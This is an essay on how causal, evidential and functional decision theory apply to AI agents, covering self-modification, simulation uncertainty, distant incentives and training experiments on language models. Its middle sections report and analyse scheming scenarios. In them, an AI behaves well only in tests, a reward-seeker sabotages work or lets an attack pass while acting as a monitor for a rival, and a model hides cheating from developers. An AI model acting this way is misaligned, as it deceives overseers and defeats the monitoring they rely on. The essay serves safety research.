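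Xu and Hubinger make a broader claim in *Open Problems with Myopia*. They expect causal agents to modify themselves to accept both counterfactual muggings and acausal trades, because causal decision theory earns less than functional or updateless decision theory on many problems. They are right about muggings in which Omega has not yet made its prediction or tossed the coin. At that point, becoming an agent that pays is worth $4,950 on average, because the self-modification causally affects Omega's prediction.

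The claim fails for trades with agents that the program cannot affect. Suppose, as before, that each of two distant agents can give up 1 unit to provide 5 units to the other, and that the program assigns probability q to its partner helping. The program expects 5q − 1 units if it rewrites itself to help and 5q if it doesn't. The causal rule uses the same q in both cases because the rewrite has no effect on the partner.

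A defender of the claim might answer that a good enough partner would predict whether the program was going to make the rewrite, and would help only if it was. But then the choice of whether to rewrite is another Newcomb's problem, in which the program cannot affect the prediction. A causal program treats that prediction as given and keeps its unit.

The table shows what a causal program expects to gain or lose by turning itself into a cooperator, depending on the other player.

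| Other party | Expected gain from the rewrite |
|---|---|
| Newcomb's predictor, before it studies the code | $979,000 |
| Newcomb's predictor, after it fills the boxes | −$1,000 |
| Omega, before it predicts and tosses the coin | $4,950 |
| Omega, after the coin lands tails | −$100 |
| A future copy of the program, in a twin prisoner's dilemma | 1 unit |
| A twin already running out of reach | −1 unit |
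| A trading partner in a disconnected region | −1 unit |

A commenter on Xu and Hubinger's essay imagined a causal agent watching acausal traders and concluding that they were sacrificing utility for no reason. The same commenter found it slightly awkward that updateless agents would do better on the problems that agents in our universe face. Both remarks can be true, because only predictors that an agent can influence, such as those who will study it later, give it a causal reason to change.

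### Regions that are only partly cut off

A program may be able to affect a region when it rewrites itself but not when it later acts. Suppose engineers are about to copy a causal program onto a second machine, and the two copies will later play the prisoner's dilemma. If the program first rewrites itself to cooperate with its copies, each will get 1 unit instead of 0, so it does. The engineers then make the copies and seal both machines perfectly. Each copy now gives up a unit for a twin that it cannot affect. The seals work, but the programs no longer follow causal decision theory. An engineer who relies on a program's indifference therefore needs to know how the program could have changed itself before its machine was sealed.

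An outsider may also know the program only through an old copy of its code. If the engineers forecast its behaviour from the version they installed, nothing it changes inside the room will alter their forecast, so it has no reason to rewrite itself to influence them. If they might inspect the new code, it has the same kind of reason to rewrite itself as it has to act on any other small chance of influence.

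Distance sets a sharper limit on which agents a causal program would rewrite itself for. If a program on Earth rewrote itself today, the news could in principle reach any galaxy still within range of our signals, and agents there could wait for it before deciding whether to help. Agents farther away can never receive the news, so a causal program would not rewrite itself to gain their help.

This assumes that the program can write exactly the successor it wants. Suppose instead that its only alternative to its present code is a complete functional decision theory, and that it expects one Newcomb game and one request to spend $1,000 on a distant partner. Switching gains it $979,000 in the game and loses it $1,000 on the partner, so it would switch. It would then help a partner it cannot reach, but only as a side effect of switching to do better in the game. How often this would happen depends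 on how hard the narrower rule is to write, which nobody has measured.

A short horizon removes much of the motive to rewrite. A program that counts only the morning's rewards gains nothing from money it will win in the afternoon. In the button game, a rewrite that made its successors kinder would bring it no reward.

### An agent that may be a simulation

A predictor might make its forecast by running a simulation of the agent, so the agent looking at the boxes might be that simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) starts from this possibility. If the agent is the simulation, taking only one box causes the predictor to put the million in the real opaque box, so causal decision theory might recommend taking only one box.

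Suppose the agent gives even odds to being the simulation and to being the real player. If it is the simulation, taking one box adds $1,000,000 to the real player's winnings. If it is the real player, taking one box loses $1,000. What it should do depends on whose winnings it cares about:

| What the agent cares about | Gain from one box if simulated (0.5) | Gain from one box if real (0.5) | Expected gain |
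|---|---|---|---|
| The real player's money | $1,000,000 | −$1,000 | $499,500 |
| Only money that it receives itself | $0 | −$1,000 | −$500 |

The first agent, like an AI that wants money to reach a real charity, takes one box. It would do so even if it put its chance of being the simulation at one in a thousand, since the threshold for taking one box is 1 in 1,001. The second agent, like an AI that wants only the reward of its own current run, takes both boxes, because if it is a simulation it will never spend any of the money.

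The sealed program would also change its behaviour if it thought it might be a simulation. In the earlier case, the town council builds flood defences only if a simulated copy of the program writes the useless message. A causal program that is certain it is the real one doesn't write the message. But suppose it has even odds of being the simulation, and the defences decide whether the town prospers, which is worth a million units. It then gives up one problem to write the message, because the simulation can affect the town even though the real program can't.

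Cooper and colleagues generalise the idea to other problems like Newcomb's. They look for reasonable beliefs an agent could hold about which copy it is, under which the causal rule would lead to the policy that looks best before the game begins. Some of their approaches model the world as running simulations of the agent, while another, which they call Generalised Generalised Thirding, uses no simulations. For each approach, they prove that under certain conditions the policies that the causal rule allows include the best one. The rule may allow other policies too, so this doesn't show that a causal agent would always find the best one.

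"Thirding" is a position on the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a sleeper wakes once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. Thirders hold that when she wakes she should give heads a probability of one third, because over many repetitions a third of wakings follow heads. Halfers say one half, because she knew the coin was fair and always expected to wake. The dispute matters when the number of copies is uncertain. It makes no difference in the even-odds case above, where there is always exactly one simulation and one real player.

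### Swapped actions

Uncertainty about identity can also make causal agents cooperate with each other. Take two players, Alice and Bob, in the earlier twin prisoner's dilemma, where cooperating takes 1 unit from the cooperator and gives the other player 2. An agent that wants Alice to do well, and thinks it is equally likely to be Alice or Bob, expects cooperating to raise Alice's payoff by 0.5 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = 0.5 units, so it cooperates even though it ignores any correlation between the players.

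Xu and Hubinger get a similar result without asking the players to care about anyone but themselves. In their version, mutual defection is worth −1 to each player, and there is a 50% chance that the game swaps the two actions, rewarding Alice as if she had done what Bob tried to do, and the reverse. If one player tries to cooperate and the other tries to defect, each is equally likely to get 2 or −1, an average of 0.5. The expected rewards, Alice's first, are then:

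| | Bob tries to cooperate | Bob tries to defect |
|---|---|---|
| Alice tries to cooperate | 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Alice tries to defect | 0.5, 0.5 | −1, −1 |

Mutual cooperation is now a Nash equilibrium, which means that neither player can do better by changing only their own action. Each player also does better by cooperating whatever the other tries. If the probability of a swap is s, defecting against a cooperator is worth 2 − 3s on average, so mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium when s is below 50%, as long as it is above one third. Xu and Hubinger compare this to the philosopher John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose rules for a society without knowing what place they will have in it.

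They apply the same reasoning to time. Suppose that pressing a button gives an agent 1 unit but takes 10 units from every agent after step 1,000. An agent that knows it is at step 5 presses. An agent that doesn't know its step expects to lose 10 units times the probability that it is past step 1,000. If that probability is above 10%, it doesn't press, even though it is still perfectly myopic. They worry that an AI that can't tell whether it is in training or deployment may behave deceptively in case it is in training, because the possible benefit outweighs the loss from deceiving.

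Designers can exploit such uncertainty. *Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* describes a principal, the party who hands over a task, putting an AI through a series of tests and erasing its memory after each one. The principal can then use the AI's behavior in the tests to decide whether to deploy it. In every test and in the real task, the AI chooses between the principal's preferred action and its own, which are the same if the AI is aligned. A misaligned AI would like to behave well in the tests and badly afterwards, but it doesn't know whether it is in a test or the real task.

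To see how much this could help, suppose there are nine tests and the principal deploys the AI only if it passes them all. A misaligned AI that could recognise the real task would always get its way. One that could not would have to use the same probability x of pleasing the principal every time, so its chance of passing all nine tests and then getting its way would be x⁹(1 − x). This chance is highest when x is 0.9, where it is about 3.9%.

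### Restricting what the agent believes

If an agent can stop being indifferent because it doubts its identity, a designer might try to rule out those doubts. Xu and Hubinger's requirement about anthropic uncertainty was meant to do this, but one commenter doubted that anyone could enforce it precisely enough.

Xu and Hubinger also suggest that planning with only the most probable world-model, as BoMAI does, might avoid the problem. The same commenter thought this would help only if the agent suspected it was in a simulation but considered that unlikely. Suppose an agent has two models, one in which it is real and one in which it is the predictor's simulation. If it gives the simulation a probability of 0.4, it takes both boxes as though simulations didn't exist. At 0.6, it acts as though it were certainly simulated, which leaves it further from indifference than weighing both models would.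 The respondent accepted that the method doesn't help much, but held that uncertainty might still be undesirable in such an agent.

Designers could restrict the agent's goal instead. As the Newcomb table shows, an agent that cares only about the reward of its own run has no reason to influence the world of anyone simulating it. This works as long as the simulator doesn't interfere with that reward, since a simulator who controls the reward can make the agent care about almost anything.

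### Incentives from a distance

A region that the agent cannot affect may still affect the agent, and the people there may want something from it. They cannot change what a causal agent does just by predicting its behaviour, because the agent treats a forecast it can no longer influence as a fixed fact. The commitment that led a causal oracle to follow its partner's plan did so by changing which answer would score best. They therefore need to make the agent's reward depend on what it does.

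In *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?* (February 2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, considers how parties other than its developers could influence a reward-seeker, an AI whose goal is reward itself. A rival nation, for example, could reinforce the AI's actions long afterwards, or commit to running many copies of it in simulated deployments with different incentives. This matters because people usually picture a reward-seeker as responding only to the rewards that its developers administer, and consider it safer for that reason.

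Developers have fairly tight control over the rewards they give in training and deployment, but they can't stop anyone else from making a competing offer. Mallen thinks an AI open to such offers could act like a schemer, an AI that secretly works against its developers in pursuit of its own goals. It might hide its real inclinations, or let an attack through while monitoring another AI. This could happen even if there was nothing wrong with the rewards it received in training.

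Delayed rewards work through ordinary causation. The AI acts, a record of the act survives, and someone later reads the record and rewards the AI. That person is in the AI's future, so their part of the world is not causally disconnected from the AI. For the offer of a delayed reward to influence the AI, the AI must expect the record to last and must value reward that arrives much later. An agent that counts only the rewards of the current episode would ignore the offer, unless it considered later reinforcement of an action to be part of that action's reward.

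A short horizon doesn't give this protection against simulated deployments, because whoever runs a simulation controls the rewards of the current episode inside it. Suppose a rival promises to run 1,000 simulations in which sabotage earns a reward of 1 and honest work earns 0. In the real deployment, honest work earns 1 and sabotage earns 0. The AI can't tell the simulations from reality, and it thinks there is a 1% chance that the rival will keep its promise.

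The AI's estimate of its chance of being in a simulation depends on whether it reasons as a thirder or a halfer. A thirder weights each possibility by the number of copies in it. There are on average 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 simulated copies for the one real copy, so the AI puts its chance of being simulated at 10/11, or about 91%, and commits sabotage. A halfer keeps the 1% chance that the simulations exist and divides it among the copies, so the AI puts its chance of being simulated at just under 1% and works honestly. To predict whether such a threat would succeed, a designer would have to know how the AI reasons about which copy it is.

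The promise must also be believable. Once the AI has acted, the rival gains nothing further by rewarding it, so a rival that followed causal decision theory would keep its word only for some other reason, such as wanting later AIs to trust it. But recording a high reward takes very few resources, and a party that had just won a great deal might well be willing to do it. The developers can make promises too. An AI weighing them against a rival's would have to guess who will be able to deliver the reward, which could give it a reason to side with whoever it expects to win.

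Mallen thinks an AI might ignore all this because the pressures that shaped its thinking were local. Training reinforces whatever earns reward in training, so an AI that gave up some of that reward for a distant offer would score lower, and training would tend to remove the habit.

On the other side, he argues that distant incentives will probably not conflict with immediate ones, and that a reward-seeker might follow distant incentives when the immediate ones are relatively weak. Training would not correct an AI that accepted a distant offer only when doing so lost it no reward in training. In the example of the rival's simulations, even the halfer's AI would commit sabotage if honest work earned only a thousandth of a unit more than sabotage in the real deployment. A monitor that expects nobody to check its verdict may also have little immediate incentive to work honestly.

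A commenter on *Open Problems with Myopia* holds a similar view. The commenter expects current training to encourage AIs to ignore rewards from possible simulators, but guesses that the pressure is weak or absent because those rewards will mostly be for the same behaviour that training rewards. Good conduct in training is therefore poor evidence of how an AI would respond if it were later offered a reward for behaving differently.

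Outsiders could offer an AI more than rewards. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes a broader family of AIs that seek influence through deployment, or something close to the causes of that influence. A rival could tempt such an AI by promising to keep running it. An appendix to Mallen's essay adds that an AI could become complicit in a takeover it anticipates without being very responsive to distant incentives. If it expects the new rulers to control its rewards soon, the incentive is not very distant.

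Developers might try to make outside offers less attractive. In *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (March 2026), Mallen argues that developers should consider giving an AI the cheap things it wants as long as they don't catch it behaving dangerously, partly because it would then have less reason to help their adversaries. If an AI values reward only up to some maximum and already gets that maximum, a promise of more reward later gives it no further incentive. This approach would be less effective against the rival's simulations, because an AI that thought it was probably inside one would expect honest work to earn nothing there, however generous its developers were outside.

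## Which decision theory trained AI systems follow

Most current AI agents run on language models, which are AI programs that generate text. Developers train these models on a great deal of text and then often by reinforcement learning. They don't program in a decision theory, and the habits of choice that training produces may not match any one theory. Whether such a system would be as indifferent to unreachable places as the ideal causal agent depends on which choices its training rewards and how it acts in situations its training didn't cover.

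### The overseer's theory and the agent's

The calculation of an agent's reward may have a decision theory built into it. In *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems*, Oesterheld (2019) studies an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer, who may be a person or a program. After each action, the overseer scores the agent by estimating how much utility the action achieved. The overseer can use either the evidential or the causal formula for this estimate, and the agent can use either one to decide how to maximise its score.

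Suppose the agent plays Newcomb's problem against a predictor who is right 90% of the time, and the overseer counts the money afterwards. Once the overseer knows the amount, the agent's choice doesn't change the estimate, so the score is the same under both formulas. The agent then uses its own decision theory to pursue the money, taking one box if it is evidential and both if it is causal.

If the overseer never sees the money, the score can depend only on the agent's choice. An evidential overseer gives 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 points for taking one box and 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000 for taking both. Because the choice causes the score, even a causal agent takes one box. A causal overseer always gives 1,000 more points for taking both, so even an evidential agent takes both.

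| Agent | Overseer | Overseer sees the money | Overseer sees only the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Causal | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Causal | Evidential | Two boxes | One box |
| Evidential | Causal | One box | Two boxes |
| Evidential | Evidential | One box | One box |

Nobody can check what happened in a region that the agent cannot affect and that cannot affect the agent's surroundings, so the overseer's decision theory determines how the agent is rewarded for choices concerning that region. Oesterheld's example is an agent whose decisions correlate with those of agents in distant parts of the world. An overseer who follows evidential decision theory could reward the sealed program for writing its useless message to the town, and a program that follows causal decision theory would then write it to raise its score. The overseer's theory has the same kind of influence in MONA,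 where the overseer approves each step before seeing what it leads to.

An overseer who accepts causal decision theory agrees with evidentialists that an agent that has just taken both boxes probably has only $1,000. If her scores reflect this, she teaches the agent to take one box, which she considers a mistake. To teach it to take both, she has to give scores that don't match what she believes.

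On Oesterheld's analysis, designers who want the overseer's decision theory to prevail should have the overseer assign the reward before learning anything new about the world. This makes the reward less accurate and may slow learning. If the overseer looks at both the action and its results, the designers need to align the agent's decision theory as well as the overseer's. Oesterheld assumes that the agent already has a model of the world and follows either causal or evidential decision theory. He leaves open which theory a learning program would come to follow.

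### What a learner settles on

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies programs whose surroundings respond to their general policy as well as to each action. For example, if other drivers know that a type of self-driving car is timid, they may cut it off more often, regardless of how the car drives that day.

The programs they analyse are value-based learners, such as Q-learners, which usually take the action with the highest estimated reward and sometimes try another. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box is full with probability p, where p is the learner's own probability of taking one box. Taking one box pays 10 if the box is full and nothing otherwise. Taking both pays 15 if it is full and 5 otherwise. The expected payoffs are therefore

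one box: 10p

both boxes: 10p + 5

and the learner's average over all its choices is

p · 10p + (1 − p) · (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p.

A learner that always took one box would average 10, and one that always took both would average 5. But whatever p is, the learner earns 5 more on the rounds when it takes both, so it learns to take both more often. This lowers p, which reduces both payoffs. The learner ends up taking both boxes and earning 5.

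Bell and colleagues prove that if such a learner settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the learner takes is the best one available given that it follows the policy. The theorem assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate and that it eventually almost always takes the action with the highest estimate. In a symmetric game against an opponent with the same policy, a policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it. The twin prisoner's dilemma has only one such equilibrium, in which both defect.

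Some learners never converge on a policy. In the story of Death and the traveller, if Death can predict only the traveller's policy, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that usually takes the action it rates highest and only rarely experiments never chooses that evenly, so it can't converge. In Newcomb's problem, a learner that experiments too little may settle on taking one box if it stops trying both boxes before it learns how much they pay.

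These gaps in the theorem leave some room for cooperation. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022), simple Q-learners in a prisoner's dilemma may enter cycles in which they cooperate much of the time. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) proves that a Q-learner playing against itself can move from constant defection to cooperation if its initial estimates are optimistic enough and it doesn't experiment. The players in that proof play many rounds and remember the previous one, so defecting now can change what the other player does next. A causal agent could cooperate for the same reason, so the result doesn't show that learners cooperate with a twin they cannot affect.

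### Why common training favours defection

Bell and colleagues left policy-gradient methods, which developers commonly use on language models, to future work. These methods adjust the model directly, making well-rewarded answers more likely. In one widely used version, GRPO, the model answers the same prompt several times, and training reinforces the answers that score above the group's average. *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* describes an experiment that used this kind of training and explains why the training should favour defection.

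Take a group of 16 answers in which 8 cooperate, and score each by its average payoff against the other 15. With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the scores are

cooperator: (7 × 1 + 8 × (−1)) / 15 ≈ −0.07

defector: (8 × 2 + 7 × 0) / 15 ≈ 1.07.

The group's average is 0.5, so training makes defection more likely. The scores for defection and cooperation differ by 17/15 whenever the group contains both kinds of answer. If all 16 answers are the same, every score equals the average and training reinforces neither.

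In a very large group, the average score equals the model's probability of cooperating. Training therefore drives the average towards 0, although a model that always cooperated would earn 1. Some readers of the Kimi experiment took this to mean that the training method was broken. Others replied that the method improves the model's results against an opponent whose behaviour stays fixed, and that the final model would do better than the original against the same opponent. In self-play, however, the opponent also cooperates less as training continues.

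All 16 answers come from the same model with the same probability of cooperating, and chance determines which ones do. Whether one answer cooperates is therefore no evidence about whether another does, and the training method in effect holds the other player fixed, as a causal agent would. One commenter argued that PPO, another common method, leads to evidential behaviour instead, but agreed that it favours causal behaviour when the reward comes directly from the payoff table. If a second AI based the reward on how well it expected the model to do, it would act as Oesterheld's overseer, and an evidential overseer could teach the model to take one box.

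Defection also doesn't prove that a model reasons causally. Suppose an evidential model thinks its probability of cooperating is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Cooperating should raise its estimate to 2/3, and defecting should lower it to 1/3. Its choice therefore changes its twin's expected chance of cooperating by only a third, less than the half it needs to justify cooperating, so it defects. It also defects if it has measured its own probability exactly, because its choice then gives it no new evidence about its twin. If it is sure that it either always cooperates or always defects, it cooperates, because it expects its twin to make the same choice.

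### Training that selects whole policies

Other ways of training favour cooperation between copies. Suppose a trainer rewards two copies for their total payoff, and that total is 2 when both cooperate, 1 when only one does and 0 when both defect. Each copy adds 1 to the total by cooperating, whatever the other does. A trainer could also create many variants of a model, let each play against its own copies, and keep the variants that score highest. A variant that always cooperates earns 1 and one that always defects earns 0, so the trainer keeps the cooperators.

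Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested for a related effect over time in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their test resembles the button game, so the learner in effect plays a prisoner's dilemma with its later self. They set the learners' objective to count only the immediate reward, so a learner that ignored later rewards would always defect.

Some learners cooperated anyway. Population-based training, which runs many learners at once and replaces the worst with altered copies of the best, could produce learners that took later steps into account, because it copied the learners that had done well over a longer period. Q-learning sometimes did too. Both methods passed the test when the researchers kept moving learners between environments, so that no learner faced the effects of its own earlier actions. These were small programs in a toy problem, but the same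 thing could happen if a designer uses a myopic reward inside a larger training process that selects for long-run success.

### If a model seeks reward

A model that defects in training has not necessarily become a causal reasoner. In "Reward-seekers will probably behave according to causal decision theory" (March 2026), Redwood Research argues that it probably has if it seeks reward for the current episode. Such a model would defect against copies of itself and break unenforceable promises. Training would remove any habit of cooperating on evidential grounds with copies in other episodes, for the same reason that it discourages giving up reward for distant offers.

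Without that condition, causal behaviour in training may not carry over to other situations. A model could imitate causal reasoning to protect different goals, just as it could pretend to share its developers' aims. It could also learn some other tendency that happened to earn reward. For instance, a model trained on stories about rival traders might learn to undercut rivals without learning anything general about its copies.

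Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning makes models seek reward. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, graders reward a certain coding style while another authority, such as the developer, prefers the opposite style. The other set reverses the two preferences. The more the copies' coding styles differ in the direction their graders reward, the more the model seeks reward.

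They applied this measure to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The model sided with the grader more as training went on, while its preferences among the other authorities changed little. Whether a late version broke a promise to finish a task depended heavily on which behaviour it believed the grader rewarded. As a check, they also tested an open model that Redwood had trained to cheat for reward. Its gap on one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

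Anthropic's reports on its own models contain similar evidence, though it is weaker than the o3 result because a model can be aware of a grader without trying to please it. According to Højmark and colleagues, the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes a monitor that detected awareness of the grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. The card for Claude Fable 5 reports that the model increasingly kept track of whether it could exploit its environment for reward. None of these measurements test how a model treats its copies.

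Even a causal reward-seeker will try to influence other episodes if it values the reward in them. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* (March 2026) points out that training text usually refers to an AI by a single name, so a model may learn to count every copy with its weights as itself. It might then want reward for all of them. In a training method called confessions, a model first does a task and then, in a separate episode, earns reward for honestly reporting whether it cheated. A model that cares about all its episodes may hide the cheating so that developers don't close the loophole, even though this lowers its reward for the confession.

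If episodes affect each other in this way, training penalises concern for other episodes. The model may lose that concern, or may learn to hide it until training is over. This pressure is weak when episodes don't interact, as in much current training. The essay divides near-future reward-seekers into three groups: 55% that care only about the current episode, 25% that care about more than that and behave strategically to protect this goal, and 20% that care about more but don't protect the goal. By these guesses, there is a 45% chance that a reward-seeker would have a reason to influence later episodes.

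### Training Kimi to defect

The Kimi experiment tested whether training a model to defect would also change the views it expressed on decision theory. The researchers used Kimi K2.6, a language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and wrote 32 prompts in which it played a single prisoner's dilemma against another instance with the same weights and the same prompt. Some were stories about fishing captains, climbers or ministries setting their arms budgets. Others were more abstract, such as one in which both instances wrote a haiku and their scores depended only on whether each haiku mentioned a river. Defecting against a cooperator earned 2 points in some prompts and 10 in others.

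The prompts avoided words such as "prisoner", "cooperate", "defect" and "twin", but Kimi reliably identified the game. It generated 16 answers to every prompt at each of 70 steps, and the researchers scored these answers against one another as in the calculation above. Its behaviour had settled by the end.

In one prompt, two market vendors could each hold their price or slash it. At the first training step, Kimi reasoned that slashing was better whatever the other vendor did, but that an identical vendor would make the same choice, so it held its price. It still held halfway through training. At step 70, it again considered that the other vendor was identical, but it concluded that both would see that slashing was the dominant choice, and it slashed its price.

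The researchers then asked Kimi 1,000 times which decision theory it thought was correct. The trained model named causal decision theory 3.4 times as often as the original model did. Most of the trained model's other answers favoured functional or updateless theories, and few favoured evidential decision theory itself.

They also gave it 130 attitude questions from DTBench, a benchmark of Newcomb-like problems that Oesterheld and others published in 2024. The benchmark classifies each answer as agreeing with evidential decision theory only, causal decision theory only, both or neither. After training, 24 answers moved from evidential only to causal only, 2 moved the other way, and 1 moved from neither to causal only. On balance, about 32% of the answers that had been evidential only moved to causal only.

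Only 3 of the 24 answers were about prisoner's dilemmas against copies. Another 7 involved a predictor and 8 involved several parties, so the change extended beyond the game Kimi had trained on. Kimi still answered just under 90% of the benchmark's capability questions correctly, so it had not simply become worse at reasoning about decisions.

Even after training, Kimi's answers depended heavily on how the researchers worded the question. Before training, it never said that cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma was irrational, but afterwards it said so in 18 of 20 samples. When asked whether LessWrong, an online forum whose members tend to favour one-boxing, recommends irrational behaviour in that game, it answered no in all 20 samples, both before and after training. Its reasoning suggested that the mention of the forum led it back to favouring cooperation.

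*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* presents these results as a demonstration that the effect is possible. The researchers chose the environment to make the effect easy to observe, and they think developers are very unlikely to train commercial models on such direct copies of the twin prisoner's dilemma. Ordinary multi-agent training might push models in the same direction, but the effect would probably be weaker and noisier, and developers might easily override it with other training. However, developers might also run multi-agent training for far more than 70 steps. The researchers have no good estimate of how large the effect would be in such training.

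A commenter suggested a more modest explanation for Kimi's answers. Texts about decision theory often associate causal reasoning with defection, so a model that learns to defect may also learn to endorse causal decision theory. Kimi's stated views would still have changed, but that wouldn't show that it had adopted causal reasoning about everything else.

### Telling models how similar their partner is

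In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine existing language models respond to similar partners, without further training. They gave the models a prisoner's dilemma and a score between 0% and 100% for their similarity to the other player. Every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time when the prompt didn't mention similarity, but the models' behaviour varied widely when it included a score.

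| Model | Behaviour as the stated similarity rises |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B | Switches sharply from defecting to cooperating |
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20 | Moves more gradually from defecting to cooperating |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | Moves from defecting to cooperating |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates up to 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Defects at every level |
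| GPT-4o | Chooses unpredictably at every level, with cooperation rising slowly |

The six models in the first three rows always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%. They reached full cooperation between 60% and 80% similarity. The researchers took only 10 samples for each decision, so the percentages are rough, but there is a clear difference between a model that always cooperates with a perfect match and one that never does.

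Kundu and colleagues also used another language model to classify the reasons the models gave. Getting the best result for themselves was an important consideration for every model, but the players' total welfare rarely was. Arguments resembling Hofstadter's superrationality became more common as similarity rose, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. Even at 100% similarity, GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker whose choice it couldn't control, and so it defected.

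Many of the other models treated the similarity score, s, as the probability that the other player would make the same choice as they did. They usually assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, though a few assumed it would do the opposite of what they did. With the payoffs of the twin prisoner's dilemma, a model that makes the first assumption expects 2s − 1 from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so it cooperates when s is above a half. Under the second assumption, the threshold is three quarters, as it was for an evidential agent with an imperfect twin. Two models that use the same decision theory could therefore make different choices when the score is 60%.

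Kundu and colleagues formalise this reasoning as a new kind of equilibrium. A shared strategy is an equilibrium if no player expects to gain by switching to another, assuming that each other player will make the same switch with probability b and otherwise keep the original strategy. This is an ordinary Nash equilibrium when b is 0, and the shared strategy that is best for all the players when b is 1. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is an equilibrium when b is at most a half, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium when b is at least a half.

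Some results suggest that the models weren't weighing evidence very carefully. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when the prompt said only that a similarity score existed but was unavailable. Gemini and Claude responded to scores that were random noise. Some models cooperated much less when the prompt described the same comparison in terms of differences instead of similarities. These models may have been responding partly to the language of similarity, which suggests cooperation.

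### Capability and stated views

More capable models have tended to express more sympathy for evidential decision theory. Kundu and colleagues credit Oesterheld and others with showing this trend in 2025, and quote Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found the same correlation. In the Kimi experiment, the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 100 times each to name their favourite decision theory, and both named functional decision theory every time.

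DTBench doesn't separate functional from evidential decision theory, so a model that favours the first can appear to favour the second. The two theories give different advice about a region whose events merely correlate with the model's choice. In the discussion of the Kimi experiment, one of DTBench's developers said they would like to add questions about updatelessness, but that evidential and causal decision theory are better defined.

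Developers have been using more reinforcement learning, so the trend is surprising if this training pushes models towards causal decision theory. The same developer took the trend as evidence that AI companies weren't yet doing much of the relevant multi-agent training. Companies may also be rewarding teams of agents for their joint results, which would favour cooperation. Another commenter thought that models might pick up their views from the people they imitate, and that reinforcement learning could still push their behaviour the other way.

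A model's answer may also depend on who seems to be asking. People who ask about functional decision theory are often enthusiasts, and one commenter suspected that models tell them what they want to hear. On this view, a model has no single decision theory, because it can argue for any of them in the right context. The LessWrong question is consistent with this, since just mentioning the forum made Kimi defend cooperation again.

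### Choices with real stakes

The similarity scores and the benchmark questions concerned imaginary payoffs, so the models had nothing to gain or lose by their answers. Kimi's answers during training did have consequences, because they determined how its weights changed, and Kimi learned to defect. But training would have changed the weights whether or not Kimi cared about its score, so this result doesn't show what Kimi would do when something it valued was at stake.

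Cooperation within a group of AI agents is weak evidence of which decision theory they follow. In a reply to Mallen in *Alex Mallen's Shortform*, a commenter described being surprised by incidents in which groups of OpenAI agents coordinated with one another and some agents sacrificed themselves. But agents in a group can usually affect each other and may share a task or a reward, and a causal agent could also cooperate under those conditions.

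Another commenter on the Kimi experiment called for a benchmark of how models behave in actual decision environments, and predicted that the most capable models would choose as functional decision theory recommends, in line with their stated views. To test whether a model is indifferent to a disconnected region, such a benchmark would have to prevent the copies from influencing each other and make cooperating require the model to give up some of what it was trying to get. It would also have to vary how closely the copies' choices matched, because a model following evidential decision theory would defect, as a causal one does, if the match were poor enough.
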